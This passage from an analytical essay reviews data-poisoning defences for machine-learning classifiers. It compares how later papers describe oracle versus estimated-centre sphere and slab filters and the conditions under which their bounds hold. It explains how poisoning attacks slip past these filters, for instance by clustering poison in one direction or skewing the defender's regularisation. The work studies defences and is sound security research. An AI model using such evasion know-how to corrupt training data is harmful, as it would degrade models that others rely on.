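None of the three NeurIPS referees for the paper by Steinhardt and colleagues objected that the oracle was unrealistic. One thought the weakness of data-dependent filters was "somewhat hidden" in the experimental sections and wanted the introduction and discussion to emphasise it. In the published version, only the introduction does. The same referee warned that readers might misinterpret the term "certificate", which has a strong meaning in complexity theory, but Steinhardt and colleagues kept it.

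Another referee asked whether a defender who knew the true mean could also use the covariance, or some other statistic, to design a better defence. The question is a good one, because a defender who knows the whole distribution knows far more than two centres. Steinhardt and colleagues mention covariance only as an idea for future filters.

### Later descriptions

In the related-work section of their 2018 paper, Koh and colleagues wrote that the 2017 paper shows the sphere and slab to be "sufficient for defending" models trained on MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish. They did not state the poison fraction or the source of the centres there. Because they define both filters as fitted on the pooled data, a reader would naturally apply the claim to estimated centres, for which it is false at 30% poison. Earlier in the same paper, they limited the claim to "low values of ε" and said that it holds "to a lesser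 extent" for Dogfish.

With these limits, the summary is reasonable for MNIST-1-7, where Koh and colleagues' own influence attack had no appreciable effect with 3% poison. It is generous for Dogfish, where the same attack raised test error from 1% to 5% with 1% poison, and to 8% with 3%. This doesn't contradict the 2017 bound, which limits training loss, because attacks on Dogfish can raise test error much more than training error. Koh and colleagues also set looser thresholds, which constrain the attacker less.

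Wang and colleagues wrote that they were following four earlier works, including the 2017 and 2018 papers, in assuming a filter built from "a clean initialization data set that the poisoner cannot corrupt". This is wrong for the 2018 paper, where the defender fits every filter on the pool, and partly right for the 2017 paper. There, Steinhardt and colleagues described their fixed filters as "trained independently" of the poison, which would cover a clean initial sample, but their experiments used the true centres.

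The misattribution doesn't affect Wang and colleagues' results, because they state their assumption plainly. However, they call their filters "data-dependent". In 2017, Steinhardt and colleagues used that term for filters that poison can influence, and in their terminology a filter built from a clean sample is fixed. A reader who missed the change of meaning could take the good results for Wang and colleagues' slab as evidence for the slab that failed at 30% poison.

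The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes the 2017 method as removing points "far from their respective class centroids", but doesn't explain how the defender knows the centroids. It credits this method and the work of Diakonikolas and colleagues with "promising results for regression and classification settings". The 2017 experiments covered only classification, and the survey doesn't mention the failure on IMDB.

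Goldblum and colleagues also write that the methods in this group guarantee that a filter will identify any single point with a large effect on the model. For the sphere and slab, Steinhardt and colleagues proved only a limit on the total loss that a whole set of accepted points can cause, and that limit may be high. Goldblum and colleagues do warn in their survey that the 2018 attacks bypass some outlier filters, and that outlier detection on raw inputs works only in simple, low-dimensional domains. Both warnings fit the results on text.

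### Facts to check before applying a bound

Most errors in these descriptions come from applying a result obtained under one set of conditions to a different set. The table gives the conditions for the three main groups of results.

| | Oracle filter, 2017 | Estimated centres, 2017 | Attacks of 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the centres | True distribution | Pooled data | Pooled data |
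| Thresholds | 70th percentile of clean data in the plots | Constant; choice not fully explained | Remove 5% of each class in the pool |
| Regularisation | Cap on the weights; value not given | Cap on the weights; value not given | Penalty chosen on clean data |
| Clean points that the filter deletes | Ignored in the bound | Ignored in the bound | Ignored in planning, included in the measured error |
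| Poison fraction | Up to 30% | Described as safe up to 5%; broken at 30% | 0.5% to 3% |
| Approximations in the bound | Training loss for test loss; no important clean points lost | The same, plus random sampling of attack weights | No bound; measured test error |

Regularisation is the easiest of these to overlook. Koh and colleagues chose its strength by cross-validation on the clean data, but admit in a footnote that a real defender would have to use the poisoned pool, so the poison would influence that choice too. Since stronger regularisation generally increased the damage on Enron, an attacker might benefit from pushing the defender towards it, though they didn't test such an attack.

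The 2017 bound also depends on the cap on the weights. If the defender uses a smaller cap than the one in the calculation, the reference model in the proof may exceed it, and the bound doesn't follow. With a larger cap, the limit on training loss still holds, but the possible gap between training and test loss grows in proportion to the cap.

Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, criticise earlier tests of a defence called Trim for giving the defender the true poison fraction, which they also call an oracle. Trim fits a regression model, keeps the points with the smallest errors, refits, and repeats, and the defender has to tell it how much poison to expect. Müller and colleagues added 4% poison to three datasets and ran Trim with estimates from 0% to 10%. Estimates that were too low left poison in the data, estimates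 that were too high removed useful clean points, and the model's error rose in both cases.

The last row of the table matters only for the bounds, since a measured error rate needs none of these approximations.

### A worked reading

Müller and colleagues describe the sphere filter as computing its centres "in the poisoned data". They point out that both the sphere and slab filters fail on IMDB in the 2017 paper, and conclude that neither is viable for protecting regression models.

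Müller and colleagues describe a data-dependent filter, whose centres are estimated from the poisoned data, but the IMDB result they cite comes from the oracle filter, which uses the true centres. This mistake doesn't weaken their argument, because the filter that failed used better information than the one they describe. The approximations don't weaken it either, because the 23% error on IMDB was measured. The poison fraction was 3%, close to the 2% they use in their main example, a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin.

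The inference from IMDB to other data is weak. Steinhardt and colleagues attacked a linear classifier that used 89,527 word counts, and in the same paper the same oracle filter held up well on two image datasets. The IMDB failure shows that the sphere and slab filters can't be trusted everywhere, but it doesn't show much about how they would perform on a table of patient records. Müller and colleagues had a simpler reason to leave the filters out. Both filters need class centres, and a regression problem, where the label is a quantity such as a dose, has no classes. A defender would first have to redefine the filters, for instance by dividing the doses into bands.

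### The case for oracle bounds

The argument from IMDB is still sound for that dataset, and it is the main reason to study an oracle filter, which nobody can build. Steinhardt and colleagues wrote, "if even an oracle can be attacked, then we should be worried." Comparing the oracle filter with one that uses estimated centres also helps a designer find out what needs fixing. On MNIST-1-7, the oracle filter holds at a poison fraction at which the filter with estimated centres fails, so better centres are worth pursuing, but they would not be enough on IMDB, where even the oracle filter can be attacked.

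This reasoning assumes that estimating the centres from the pool won't block an attack that the oracle lets through. The earlier example with centres at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) suggests why it usually won't. If a cluster of positive poison is 2.4 to the side of its class centre, the slab with the true centres lets it lie up to 0.5 nearer to the negative class or 0.5 further from it. With centres estimated at 3% poison, these limits become about 0.71 nearer and 0.36 further. The attacker gains some positions on the harmful side and loses only positions on the harmless side.

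If the sphere is much wider than the gap between the centres, the permitted range can move so far that the filter rejects the original position. The attacker then has to plan again, but the new range is closer to the opposite class. There is also direct evidence from IMDB, where the 2018 attacks planned against a clean filter also worked against filters fitted on the pool.

Only a successful attack shows that an oracle filter fails, because a high upper bound may just be loose, as the large gaps between bound and attack on the text datasets suggest. Even if the sphere and slab fail with true centres, a different filter that uses more of the true distribution might still work, as the referee suggested by asking about covariance.

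Koh and colleagues doubt that more knowledge of this kind would be enough. They point out that for many natural distributions, including Gaussians with many features, even a defender with a perfect model of the clean data can't stop an attacker from substantially skewing the data's averages. The attacker can place all the poisoned points in the same direction from the centre while keeping each one as typical as a clean point.
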